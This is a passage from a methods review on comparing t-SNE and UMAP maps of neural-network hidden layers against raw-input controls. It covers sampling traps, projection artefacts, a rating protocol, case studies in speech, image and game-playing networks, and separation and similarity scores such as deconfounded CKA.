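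A researcher who picks the distance that makes the hidden layer look best but keeps the default for the pixels biases the comparison in the hidden layer's favour, perhaps without noticing. Euclidean and cosine distances work on both pixels and hidden-layer activations, so both distances should be used on each. Blurring has no obvious counterpart in a layer whose neurons have no spatial arrangement, so it belongs with the hand-made features.

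### Traps in the sample

Suppose the images are 100 frames from each of ten video clips, five of cats and five of dogs. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the 1,000 images include only ten independent ones. At a perplexity of 30, almost all of a frame's neighbours come from its own clip, so a map of the pixels will probably show ten clusters, and so will a map of almost any layer. Each cluster has a single colour, which makes the map seem to separate cats from dogs even though it only separates the clips.

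Near-duplicates also occur outside video. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genotypes with t-SNE, some clusters contained only a few people, all from one family. The remedy is to keep one frame per clip (or one person per family), or to check whether a frame's nearest neighbour *from another clip* shows the same animal.

Groups can also follow a nuisance property, which varies with the category but is of no interest to the researcher. If most of the cat pictures were taken indoors, brightness alone may separate them from the dogs. Short sounds padded with silence to a common length may group by duration. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used maps to look for such confounders in a network's decisions. Clusters that the researchers outlined by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps matched the true confounder almost perfectly,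 while most automatic clusterings did poorly. So maps can reveal a nuisance property quite well, but only to someone who thinks to colour the points by it. De Bodt and colleagues advise colouring by every recorded detail, such as the date and place of collection, and mention that an oddly elongated shape can mean that the sample number was accidentally included as a feature.

The input may contain more than the analyst remembers. For example, a network that plays a ball game might receive the last four screens, and a map of its hidden layer might group positions by the speed of the ball. An input control on the current screen alone would show no such groups, because a single screen doesn't show speed, and the network would seem to have worked it out from very little. But the full input does contain the speed, since a ball at column 10 on one screen and column 14 on the next has moved four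 columns. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, likewise receives earlier positions along with the current one. For a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, the matching raw input is the whole sequence so far. The safest way to avoid leaving out part of the input is to save the array that the code passes to the first layer.

### What projections invent and distort

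Even with a fair sample and a sensible distance, the projection can produce features that aren't in the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on data whose structure they knew. They drew 500 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The map showed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2, but these disappeared at a perplexity of 30.

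Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters were also unreliable. Two clusters, one ten times as widely spread as the other, came out about the same size because t-SNE scales distances to the local density. For three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 gave a good sense of the layout, but none of the tested perplexities did so with 200 points per cluster. Two panels with different numbers of points are therefore hard to compare even at the same perplexity.

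These limits are well known, but *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and reports that practitioners still frequently use such maps to judge how clusters relate to one another.

A more troublesome result for input controls comes from Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. The reason is visible in the formula for the neighbour probabilities:

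$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} ,$$

since the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears above and below the line and cancels. The separation between clusters, however, can shrink to almost nothing. The silhouette score measures it as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Let all distances within clusters be 1 and all distances between clusters 2. The score is 0.5. Add 100 to every squared distance, and the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, with a score of about 0.015. Both data sets have exactly the same t-SNE maps.

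Independent noise in a great many dimensions has roughly this effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. So suppose that the pixels contain a lot of irrelevant variation and the network has learned to remove it. The digits would be much better separated in the hidden layer than in the pixels, and the two t-SNE maps might still look alike. Matching maps therefore show that the clusters visible in the layer were already visible in the pixels. They do not show that the layer left the separation unchanged, which takes measurements in the original spaces. (PCA beforehand breaks the exact equality, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data with very different separation.)

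They also drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. PCA barely changed, and UMAP was less affected than t-SNE. An average or blank image left in the sample by accident could similarly distort one panel but not the other.

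Researchers dispute how much structure survives the reduction to two dimensions. Chari and Pachter looked up each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data and again on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is the fraction of their combined members that appear in only one set, was consistently above 0.7. At best, a little under half of the neighbours survived, rather than the 30% the figure might suggest, because two sets of 30 that share 14 members have 46 members combined and a distance of about 0.70. To argue that such maps are arbitrary, Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and it preserved average distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

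Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores and objected that they measure only distances. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours belonged to its own type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% on the elephant and on a two-component PCA plot. A simulated data set with known classes gave the same ranking. This seems to be convincing evidence that the maps show real groups. But the silhouette scores were much higher on the maps than in the gene data, so the groups look more separate on the maps than they are. Both sides agree that nobody should use the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculation.

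In one of their smaller experiments, Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to single-cell data and then used the fitted map to place points spread uniformly at random. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells. The same could happen to the activations of an untrained network if they are placed on a map fitted to a trained layer, so each table needs its own fit.

### A panel of structureless noise

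Running the projection several times is a common check that catches some artefacts. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2 and got an unbroken circle twice and false breaks three times. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) found artefacts in some UMAP runs but not in others with identical settings.

But an artefact can also appear in every run. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. On one set, a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the runs agreed so closely that their median was almost identical to a single map, and all of them showed dense and sparse regions that the distribution does not have. UMAP had fitted random variation in that particular sample. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run reduced the effect without much harm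 to the quality of the maps, but larger amounts blurred the local detail.

A panel of pure noise tests for such artefacts. The simplest version is a table the same size as the real one, filled with independent Gaussian numbers. A closer match shuffles each column of the real table separately, so that every pixel keeps its own brightness values but loses its relationship to the other pixels. A third version draws from a Gaussian with the same averages and correlations as the data, which keeps the overall spread but not the gaps between clusters. If the noise panel shows clumps at some setting, clumps in the other panels at that setting are not evidence of groups.

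The noise panel doesn't replace the input control, because clumps in noise have nothing to do with the labels. With ten equally common digits, the chance that ten random points all share one digit is one in a billion, so an artefact alone will hardly ever produce clusters of a single colour, whereas structure inherited from the input easily will. The labels no longer guard against artefacts if the colours come from clustering the map itself, because every cluster then has one colour by construction. Chari and Pachter describe a less obvious version of this problem, in which common software for single-cell data passes the same graph of neighbours to the clustering and to the projection, so their agreement confirms very little.

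### A protocol

The following steps put the controls together. They assume a folder of images, a trained network and one layer of interest.

1. Write down the category, the layer, the baselines and the measure of success before drawing anything.
2. Choose the items once. Remove near-duplicates, balance the nuisance properties as far as possible, and use the same items in every table.
3. Prepare all the tables in the same way. If the activations go through PCA, so do the pixels. Fifty components may hold 90% of the variance in one table and 40% in the other, so record both figures and repeat the comparison without PCA.
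4. Project each table separately with the same method, distance and settings. Use several perplexities, for instance 5, 15, 30 and 50, and let every run continue until the layout stops changing.
5. Repeat each setting with about five seeds, and again with slight noise added to the data. Modern programs often compute the starting layout from the data, so changing the seed alone may change very little.
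6. Include the noise panel and, where possible, an untrained copy of the network.
7. Save the layouts before attaching any labels. Then colour the points by category, and in a second set of plots by brightness, length, source and date. Draw the points in random order, since one class can otherwise cover another.
8. Give the panels to raters who don't know which is which. Remove titles and axis marks, keep the same scale in both directions, and rotate each panel at random. Ask the raters to outline groups on grey points first and show them the colours afterwards.
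9. Check every group that the raters found in the original high-dimensional tables.
10. Publish all the panels, or at least the range of settings and how the result varied over it, together with the software versions.

Step 8 matters because people prefer some maps to others. De Bodt and colleagues cite user studies in which people preferred eye-catching maps, and maps with well-separated classes were more likely to catch the eye. A researcher who hopes to find digits in the hidden layer will probably look longer at that layer's panel and try more settings on it.

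The ratings can also provide a rough test, in which a rater sees one map of the trained layer among three maps of the raw inputs and picks the one with the clearest digits. Someone who sees no difference will pick the trained layer one time in four, and has a probability of about 0.001 of picking it in all five of five independent sets. The sets need different images, because five seeds on the same images would repeat the same accidents of sampling.

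## Visual comparisons of inputs and hidden layers in speech, images and games

A map of the raw inputs and a map of a hidden layer show the same items, so you can find any two items on both. Two recordings may be far apart in the input but close together in the layer, or two game screens may be almost identical as inputs but far apart in the layer. Pairs like these are better evidence about the layer than the neatness of its clusters. Studies of speech, images and games have reported several such pairs, but not all of the studies included the input map needed to support the comparison.

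### Speech

*Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (Mohamed, Hinton and Penn, 2012) used maps to find out why a speech recogniser made fewer errors with one kind of input than with another. The recogniser was a deep belief network that identified the phone (speech sound) at each moment of a recording. Its layers first learned to model the sound without labels, one layer at a time, before ordinary training with labels.

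Filter-bank features and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) come from the same spectrum. Filter-bank features give the energy in 40 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. A cosine transform turns those energies into nearly uncorrelated numbers, and the first dozen are the MFCCs. With total energy and rates of change added, a 10-millisecond frame has 123 filter-bank numbers or 39 MFCC numbers. The network receives 15 filter-bank frames or 17 MFCC frames at once, so one raw input is a vector of 1,845 or 663 numbers.

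The researchers made the maps from two sentences that all 24 test speakers in TIMIT, a standard collection of English speech, had read aloud. They ran t-SNE on the input windows and on layers 1 and 8 of two eight-layer networks, one for each kind of input, and plotted six of the speakers in different colours.

On the filter-bank input map, windows from different speakers already lined up for some voiceless sounds, such as /s/ and /sh/. The MFCC windows were scattered across their map. In both networks, windows from different speakers for the same stretch of speech moved closer together in deeper layers, more strongly in the filter-bank network, and by layer 8 voices that differed in the input were side by side. Consecutive windows share nearly all their frames, so a window's nearest neighbour is likely to be the same speaker's next window, but that overlap can't explain why different speakers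 line up.

The two input maps look different even though they show the same recordings. The cosine transform in its usual form is a rotation, which preserves distances, so the scatter in the MFCC map must come mainly from dropping the higher coefficients and rescaling every coefficient to the same spread. Each network therefore needs its own inputs as a control. Someone who compared layer 8 of the filter-bank network with the MFCC map would wrongly attribute the filter-bank features' existing alignment to training.

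Error rates supported the choice of filter-bank features. Mohamed and colleagues made a third input that kept all the coefficients from the cosine transform, so it held the same information as the filter bank. A network with three hidden layers had an error rate of 24.6% on this input, compared with 22.7% on the filter-bank features. Padding the MFCCs to 123 numbers with random noise raised the error rate from 23.8% to 25.1%. The researchers concluded that the network has difficulty ignoring irrelevant inputs.

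Mohamed and colleagues judged the alignment in their maps by eye and gave no score for it. They argue that the unlabelled stage of training already begins to separate what a person says from how they say it, but all their hidden-layer maps come from networks that had finished both stages. Because all the speakers read the same sentences, two windows with the same phone also had the same sounds before and after it, so layer 8 may be lining up phones or longer stretches of the sentence. Recordings of different sentences would help to tell which.

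Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers only to tell vowels from consonants in Dutch, and it classified 85.5% of frames correctly. On their t-SNE map of the filter-bank input, most consonants lay on the left and most vowels on the right, without a clear gap. By the third layer, the vowels formed one fairly well-defined cluster and the consonants two. The weak division in the input had become much stronger, as you would hope for the category the network was learning.

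The paper also makes a more ambitious claim, that the network learned categories nobody had taught it. When the researchers coloured the third-layer map by phoneme, frames of the same phoneme lay together, and plosives such as /p/ and /t/ stood apart from fricatives such as /s/. But they show only the third layer with these labels. They could have tested the claim by recolouring the input map they had already drawn. There is reason to expect groups on that map too, because, as the paper explains, the way a speaker produces a consonant affects its spectrum.

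The same gap makes a negative result hard to interpret. The third layer showed few clear clusters for the place of articulation of consonants, meaning where in the mouth the speaker narrows the airflow. The input map may never have shown such clusters, or the network may have lost them because its task didn't require them.

In *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018) studied a network with 286 filter-bank inputs and hidden layers of 512, 9 and 512 neurons. They plotted the two wide layers, but not the inputs, with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the phone labels to choose its directions. Both plots showed a triangle with vowels, strong fricatives and silence at the corners, and it was sharper in the third layer than in the first. They conclude that silence, friction and voicing are the main properties the networks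 learned, though they also mention that the triangle could reflect structure inherent in the data.

That second explanation looks quite likely. The researchers themselves suggest that the two axes may follow the energy in low and high frequency bands, and the network's inputs are energies in frequency bands. Running the same analysis on the 286 inputs, with the same labels, would be an easy way to check.

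Bai and colleagues also trained a network with a layer of only two neurons, whose activations they could plot directly, without the distortion of a projection. The vowels were arranged much as they are on the chart phoneticians use, whose axes are two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. Phoneticians measure those frequencies from the sound, so the arrangement is already present in the recordings. Training may still have helped to preserve it in only two numbers, and a comparison with an untrained two-neuron layer would help to test this.

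### Images

Rauber and colleagues used three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. They drew a raw-pixel map only for MNIST. Each map showed 2,000 test images, and they scored it by its neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that have the same label as the point, averaged over all points. A dash marks a score the paper does not give.

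| Data and type of network | Raw pixels | Last hidden layer, untrained | Last hidden layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 89.12% | 83.78% | 98.36% |
| SVHN, fully connected | – | 20.94% | 67% |
| SVHN, convolutional | – | – | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | – | – | 53.43% |

The researchers were surprised that the maps of the untrained MNIST layer and the pixels looked similar, because they had expected the layer to separate the digits much worse. With ten equally common digits, random neighbours would score about 10%, so the trained map on its own seems to show a gain of 88 points, but its gain over the pixels is about 9 points.

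On SVHN the untrained score is not far above chance, so most of the trained network's 67% probably comes from training. A pixel map would still be worth drawing, because a random layer can lose groups that the pixels show, as it did slightly on MNIST. The first hidden layer of the trained SVHN network scored 52.78%, so the separation increased with depth.

Rauber and colleagues also traced MNIST images through the four hidden layers of a trained network. The clusters barely moved, and the researchers concluded that later layers mainly tighten groups that the first layer has already formed. However, the traces begin at layer 1, so they leave out the step from pixels to the first layer, where most of the change may have happened. The method also makes clusters more likely to stay in place, because each layer's map started from the layer-1 layout.

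In the convolutional network's SVHN map, each digit seemed to form two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. The researchers treated this as a discovery about the network's representation, but simple arithmetic suggests that the split comes from the input. Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels in which the digit's pixels are 0 and the background's are 1. Swapping the two values changes all 1,024 pixels, for a squared distance of 1,024. Turning a 3 into an 8 on the same background might change only 60 pixels, so in pixel space a dark 3 is much closer to a dark 8 than to a light 3.

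If the real photographs follow this pattern, the trained layer separated threes and eights that were close in the input, but it didn't bring the dark and light threes together.

The follow-up experiment fits this account. Rauber and colleagues passed the photographs through an edge filter, which gives the same outline whichever side is darker, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network, or about 1,030 more test images correct, and by 0.65 points for the convolutional one. So the map led to a useful change whether or not the split was learned. (The filter also removes colour and gradual changes in brightness, which may account for part of the gain.)

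The same comparison would also be useful for single misplaced images. On the trained MNIST map, one 3 sits near the fives, and the network labels it a 5. The paper shows that the image resembles a 5. If it was already near the fives on the pixel map, the confusion was present in the raw input. If it was among the threes, training moved it to the wrong place.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Supervised Learning Method for Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a spiking network, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and put three t-SNE maps of the MNIST test digits side by side. The first shows the original images, the second a hidden layer of 6,400 neurons and the third the output layer. They say the digits become easier to separate from the first map to the last, but they give no score for this and no map of an untrained network.

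The third map shows the output layer, which has ten neurons, one for each digit. Networks of this size labelled about 96% of the test digits correctly, so the map is mostly a plot of the network's answers and could hardly have turned out otherwise. The hidden layer is more interesting because the mapped version had learned without labels, so anything it added to the pixels came from regularities in the images.

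The images on the first map aren't strictly the raw input either, because the network turns each pixel's brightness into a rate of random pulses. A fully white pixel gives about 22 pulses, give or take 5, while the image is on display. A map of the pulse counts would be a fairer control, though perhaps slightly messier.

Removing the hidden layer showed its contribution more clearly. A small version of the network reached 83.57% accuracy with 100 hidden neurons and only 57.74% without them. The pixel map doesn't show this difference, because t-SNE can separate digits in the raw pixels that ten output neurons can't classify accurately without a hidden layer.

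### Games

The best-known map of a game-playing network is in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015). It is a t-SNE plot of the activations in the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network (DQN) as it played Space Invaders. The network learned to play Atari games from screen pixels by estimating how much future reward each action would bring.

As expected, screens that looked alike mostly landed close together on the map. The argument that the network had learned something useful rests on the exceptions, screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards and lay close together. Some of these came from near the end of a level and differed in their orange bunkers, which shelter the player but no longer matter much at that stage.

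This is the right kind of evidence, but Mnih and colleagues did not map the raw screens, so "looked different" is a human judgement. Near the end of a level, most of the invaders are gone and the screen is largely black, with the bunkers covering only a small part of it. Two such screens could well be close in pixel space even if they look different to a person, in which case the layer would have changed little by placing them together.

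Hand-picked pairs also need more evidence than a map provides. A sample of 120,000 game states contains about 7.2 billion pairs. If one pair in a million were close by chance, a researcher would have 7,200 examples to choose from. Two screens can also be close on a t-SNE map without being close in the layer. Measuring distances in the layer would show whether they are close there too, and counting such pairs in an untrained network would show how often they occur without learning.

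*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) maps 120,000 states from each of three Atari games. It reduces the 512 activations of the DQN's last hidden layer to 50 dimensions with PCA, applies t-SNE, and colours the points by features computed from the raw screens, such as the position of the ball or the number of bricks left. The procedure saves each state's raw screen alongside its activations but applies t-SNE only to the activations.

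Some of their clusters have an obvious explanation in the pixels. In Pacman, the states in a cluster shared the same pattern of remaining bricks and the same player location. The first states of each game also gathered in separate zones. The network receives several recent frames at once, and at the start of a game the program replaces the missing earlier frames with zeros, so those inputs differ from all later ones over most of their pixels.

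Two other clusters are more likely to reflect something the network learned. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, an emulator error sometimes let the ball through before the player had finished digging a tunnel. These states formed their own cluster, and the network gave them high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation reflects the dynamics of the game and "not only" the pixels. The ball covers only a few pixels, so on a map of the raw pixels these states might well sit among ordinary ones with the same bricks. But if they all came from one or two incidents, they would be near-duplicates and could cluster for that reason alone.

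The other candidate comes from Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface for air. Having a diver on board determines whether surfacing refills the oxygen or costs a life, but only a few pixels show it. The layer's map had separate clusters for states with a diver. That would be a good example of a layer enlarging a small difference in the input, if the raw map didn't show the same split. Despite the separate clusters, having a diver on board didn't raise the network's value estimates, and the network sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

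Zahavy and colleagues tested their clusters against random ones. They built a simplified model of each game from the clusters and measured its quality, including how closely its values matched the network's and how rarely play moved from one cluster to another. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better. But random clusters are a weak baseline. Successive screens look alike, so clusters of raw screens would probably beat random ones too, at least on how rarely play changes cluster.

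*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) maps Atari games without using any learned layer. It applies t-SNE to the contents of the game's memory, because a map of one agent's activations gives no common basis for comparison with other agents. Such a map could show which groups belong to the game itself, regardless of which agent is playing. It is not quite an input control, since the network does not take the memory as input.

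Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, argue that Atari is a poor place to look for learned categories. Its scenes are fixed, so states with the same meaning usually have similar pixels. They used Procgen instead, a set of games with procedurally generated levels, where the same situation can appear against very different scenery. This design is better than that of any of the Atari studies, because grouping states by their pixels is less likely to reproduce the categories.

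A module added to the network learned a two-dimensional map during training, rather than after it, and divided the map into eight clusters. In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges, one cluster contained the start of a level and another the approach to the mushroom at the end. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. The average rating was between 4.10 and 4.30 in three games.

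The paper says that the clustering "goes beyond pixel distances", but it supports this with example frames, average images and raters' judgements, and doesn't compare the clusters with clusters of raw frames. The average images are partly evidence against the claim. The average of a Ninja cluster shows recognisable outlines of walls and ledges, and an average can only be sharp where its frames have similar pixels. The raters judged whether each cluster made sense, but clusters of raw frames might also have made sense to them.

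It is also unclear how much of the grouping the agent would have produced without the added module. An ordinary t-SNE map of an agent without the module showed no clear clusters in CoinRun, another of the games. The module always divides its map into at most eight groups, and Zhang and colleagues explain that training it together with the agent makes the agent's features cluster more tightly.

Procgen would allow a much more direct test. A researcher could render the same position against two different backgrounds, and two different positions against the same background. In raw pixels, the frames that share a background would probably be closer together. If the trained layer reverses that order for most positions, and an untrained copy does not, the layer has learned to group frames by what is happening in the game.

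## Measuring structure beyond the input

Two maps can look equally tidy even if one of the underlying tables separates the digits much better than the other. A score makes the comparison more exact if the researcher computes it the same way for the raw inputs and the layer.

### Scores for labelled groups

The *neighbourhood hit*, the average share of nearest neighbours with an item's own label, works in any space, not only on a map. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$, and $c_i$ is its label,

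$$\mathrm{NH}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\#\{j\in N_k(i) : c_j = c_i\}}{k}.$$

The score means little without the class sizes, since random neighbours would score 82% in a dataset with nine cats for every dog (0.9² + 0.1²). The choice of $k$ matters too, because an item in a class of five can have at most four neighbours with its label, however large $k$ is. *Understanding High Dimensional Spaces through Visual Means Employing Multidimensional Projections* (2022) plots the score as $k$ increases, which shows whether a result depends on one value of $k$.

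The *silhouette* is the score $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ from the discussion of t-SNE. Here the labels define the clusters, so $a$ is an item's average distance to the other items in its class and $b$ is its average distance to the items in the nearest other class. The average score over all items ranges from −1 to 1. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) applies the silhouette to projected activations to measure their overall layout, and the neighbourhood hit to measure their local structure.

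Neighbourhood hit and silhouette can disagree sharply. Suppose 100 threes sit at position 0 on a line, 100 more at position 10, and 100 eights at position 5. Every item's nearest neighbours share its label, so the neighbourhood hit is 100%. But a three's average distance to the other threes is about 5, the same as its distance to the eights, so its silhouette is about 0. The dark and light digits on Rauber and colleagues' map of house numbers formed this kind of split class.

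Split and merged classes are common enough to matter. In *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019), a class labelled "abnormal" formed two dense regions on a t-SNE map and was also split in a PCA plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* describes a dataset whose six classes formed only about three clusters. A low silhouette on the pixels therefore means that the pixels don't group by label, though they may still form other clear groups.

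The *adjusted Rand index* compares two ways of grouping the same items, for instance the digit labels and the output of k-means. It counts pairs. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $A$ the number that the labels put together, $B$ the number that the clustering puts together, and $T$ the number that both put together. Random clusters of the same sizes would agree on $E = AB/N$ pairs on average, and the index is

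$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{T - E}{\tfrac12(A+B) - E}.$$

If k-means splits three threes and three eights so that two threes are in one cluster and everything else is in another, then $N=15$, $A=6$, $B=7$ and $T=4$, so $E=2.8$ and the index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, is 10/15, or 0.67. The adjustment matters more with more groups. Ten random clusters agree with ten equally common labels on about 82% of pairs, because most pairs are apart in both groupings, but their adjusted index is about 0.

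The index depends on the clustering program as well as the data, so the pixels and the layer need the same program and number of clusters. Without labels, a researcher can cluster the pixels and the layer separately and use the index to compare the two results. A high value means that the layer's groups were mostly present in the input, whatever those groups correspond to.

### The full space and the map

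Researchers often compute these scores on the two-dimensional map. This measures how separate the groups look, which depends on the projection as well as the layer. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw the same map from tables with very different silhouette scores, so maps of the pixels and the layer could score equally even if the layer separates the groups much better. Scores computed in the full space, with all 784 pixels or all 1,000 neurons, avoid this problem.

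*Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) applies the same nearest-neighbour analysis to its maps of heartbeats and to the original 256-dimensional vectors. It also reports trustworthiness, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when items that are not neighbours in the full space become neighbours on the map. If trustworthiness is much lower for the pixel map than for the layer map, some of the difference between them comes from the projection.

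Silhouettes computed on a map and in the full space aren't interchangeable. *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering* (2025) used the silhouette to choose the number of clusters for 25 classes of small photographs. The clustering with the highest silhouette had 94.4% accuracy on a UMAP map and 76.8% in the original vectors. Some of that gap probably comes from k-means working better on the map. But comparing the pixels' silhouette in the full space with the layer's silhouette on a map would show a large apparent gain even if the layer had copied its input.

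### The gain and its uncertainty

The layer's gain over the input is its score minus the input's score. On Rauber and colleagues' MNIST maps, the neighbourhood hit rose from 89.12% to 98.36%, a gain of 9.24 points. Only 10.88 points were available, so the layer closed about 85% of the gap. It helps to report all three figures, because a gain of 9 points from a base of 20% would mean something quite different. (The same subtraction works for the accuracy of a linear probe.)

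A bootstrap interval estimates how much the gain would vary with a different sample of images:

1. Find each image's neighbours once in each table, using all the images.
2. For each image, subtract its neighbourhood hit in the pixels from its neighbourhood hit in the layer.
3. Draw as many of these differences as there are images, with replacement, and average them.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

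Suppose the differences for 2,000 images average 9.24 points with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is $30/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.67, and the interval runs from about 7.9 to 10.6.

Drawing the images before finding their neighbours would be a mistake, because it raises both scores and shrinks the gain. An image drawn twice has a copy of itself at distance zero, with the same label. Each image in the new sample has about one such copy on average, so with $k=6$ roughly a sixth of all neighbours would be guaranteed hits.

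Subtracting image by image also removes variation that the two tables share, since some digits are hard to place in both. If the sample contains near-duplicates, such as frames from the same video clips, the researcher should draw whole clips. The interval covers only variation from the choice of images. Another network with the same architecture, trained from a different random start, may have a different gain, so the researcher should train several and report the spread.

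### Removing the input from a similarity matrix

A gain in neighbourhood hit needs labels. A similarity matrix doesn't, and researchers often use it to compare two networks. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Subtract each column's average from the table of activations $X$, and let $K = XX^\top$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of images $i$ and $j$. If $L$ is the same matrix for the other network,

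$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. It lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if you rotate or rescale either network's activations.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the images themselves can produce a high score. If two photographs have similar pixels, they will probably produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. The matrices of two networks then resemble each other because both resemble the matrix of the inputs.

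Their correction subtracts the input's matrix $K^0$ from the layer's:

$$dK = K - \alpha K^0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

This $\alpha$ minimises the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, which is ordinary least squares. Three pairs of images illustrate this.

| Pair | Input similarity | Layer similarity | α × input similarity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
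| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Here $\alpha$ is (0.81 + 0.06 + 0.08)/(0.81 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.10. Pair A is the most similar pair in the layer, but its pixels account for that. Only pair C has much similarity that the input doesn't explain, so it is the pair to examine. For example, A could be two sevens in the same place, and C a plain seven and a barred one on opposite sides of the frame.

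To compare two networks, Cui and colleagues correct both matrices and compute CKA on what is left, a measure they call dCKA. A corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which no matrix of inner products has, so they drop the negative part and rescale the rest.

### What the correction changed

The paper's opening example uses 20 photographs from CIFAR-10 and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Two networks with heavy random noise added to every weight had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and a copy with further training on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. The scrambled pair therefore scored higher than the trained pair, which ought to have similar early features. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

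The correction seems to have removed something that obscured the comparison, but 0.43 is still high for two scrambled networks. Some of the original 0.99 may also have come from the small sample rather than the photographs, because CKA is biased upwards when there are only 20 images for a layer with thousands of activations.

In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish related networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block. They counted a pair as detected if its similarity was above the 95% range for random networks, which they made either by adding large noise to the weights or by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. The table shows the percentage of pairs detected, with the noise version before the slash and the shuffled version after it. RSA is a similar score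 that compares the rank order of distances, and dRSA is its corrected form.

| Block | CKA | dCKA | RSA | dRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
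| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 24 / 41 | 50 / 51 | 2 / 15 | 25 / 26 |

These figures come from the preprint. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Cui and colleagues replaced the table with a chart of the noise comparison and moved the results for shuffled weights to an appendix. The averages in the chart are the same. Someone who read only the main text would conclude that the correction doubles CKA's detection rate, from 24% to 50%. The correction helps less against shuffled weights, which keep the trained network's distribution of weights. There the rate rises from 41% to 51%, and nearly all of the increase comes from block 4.

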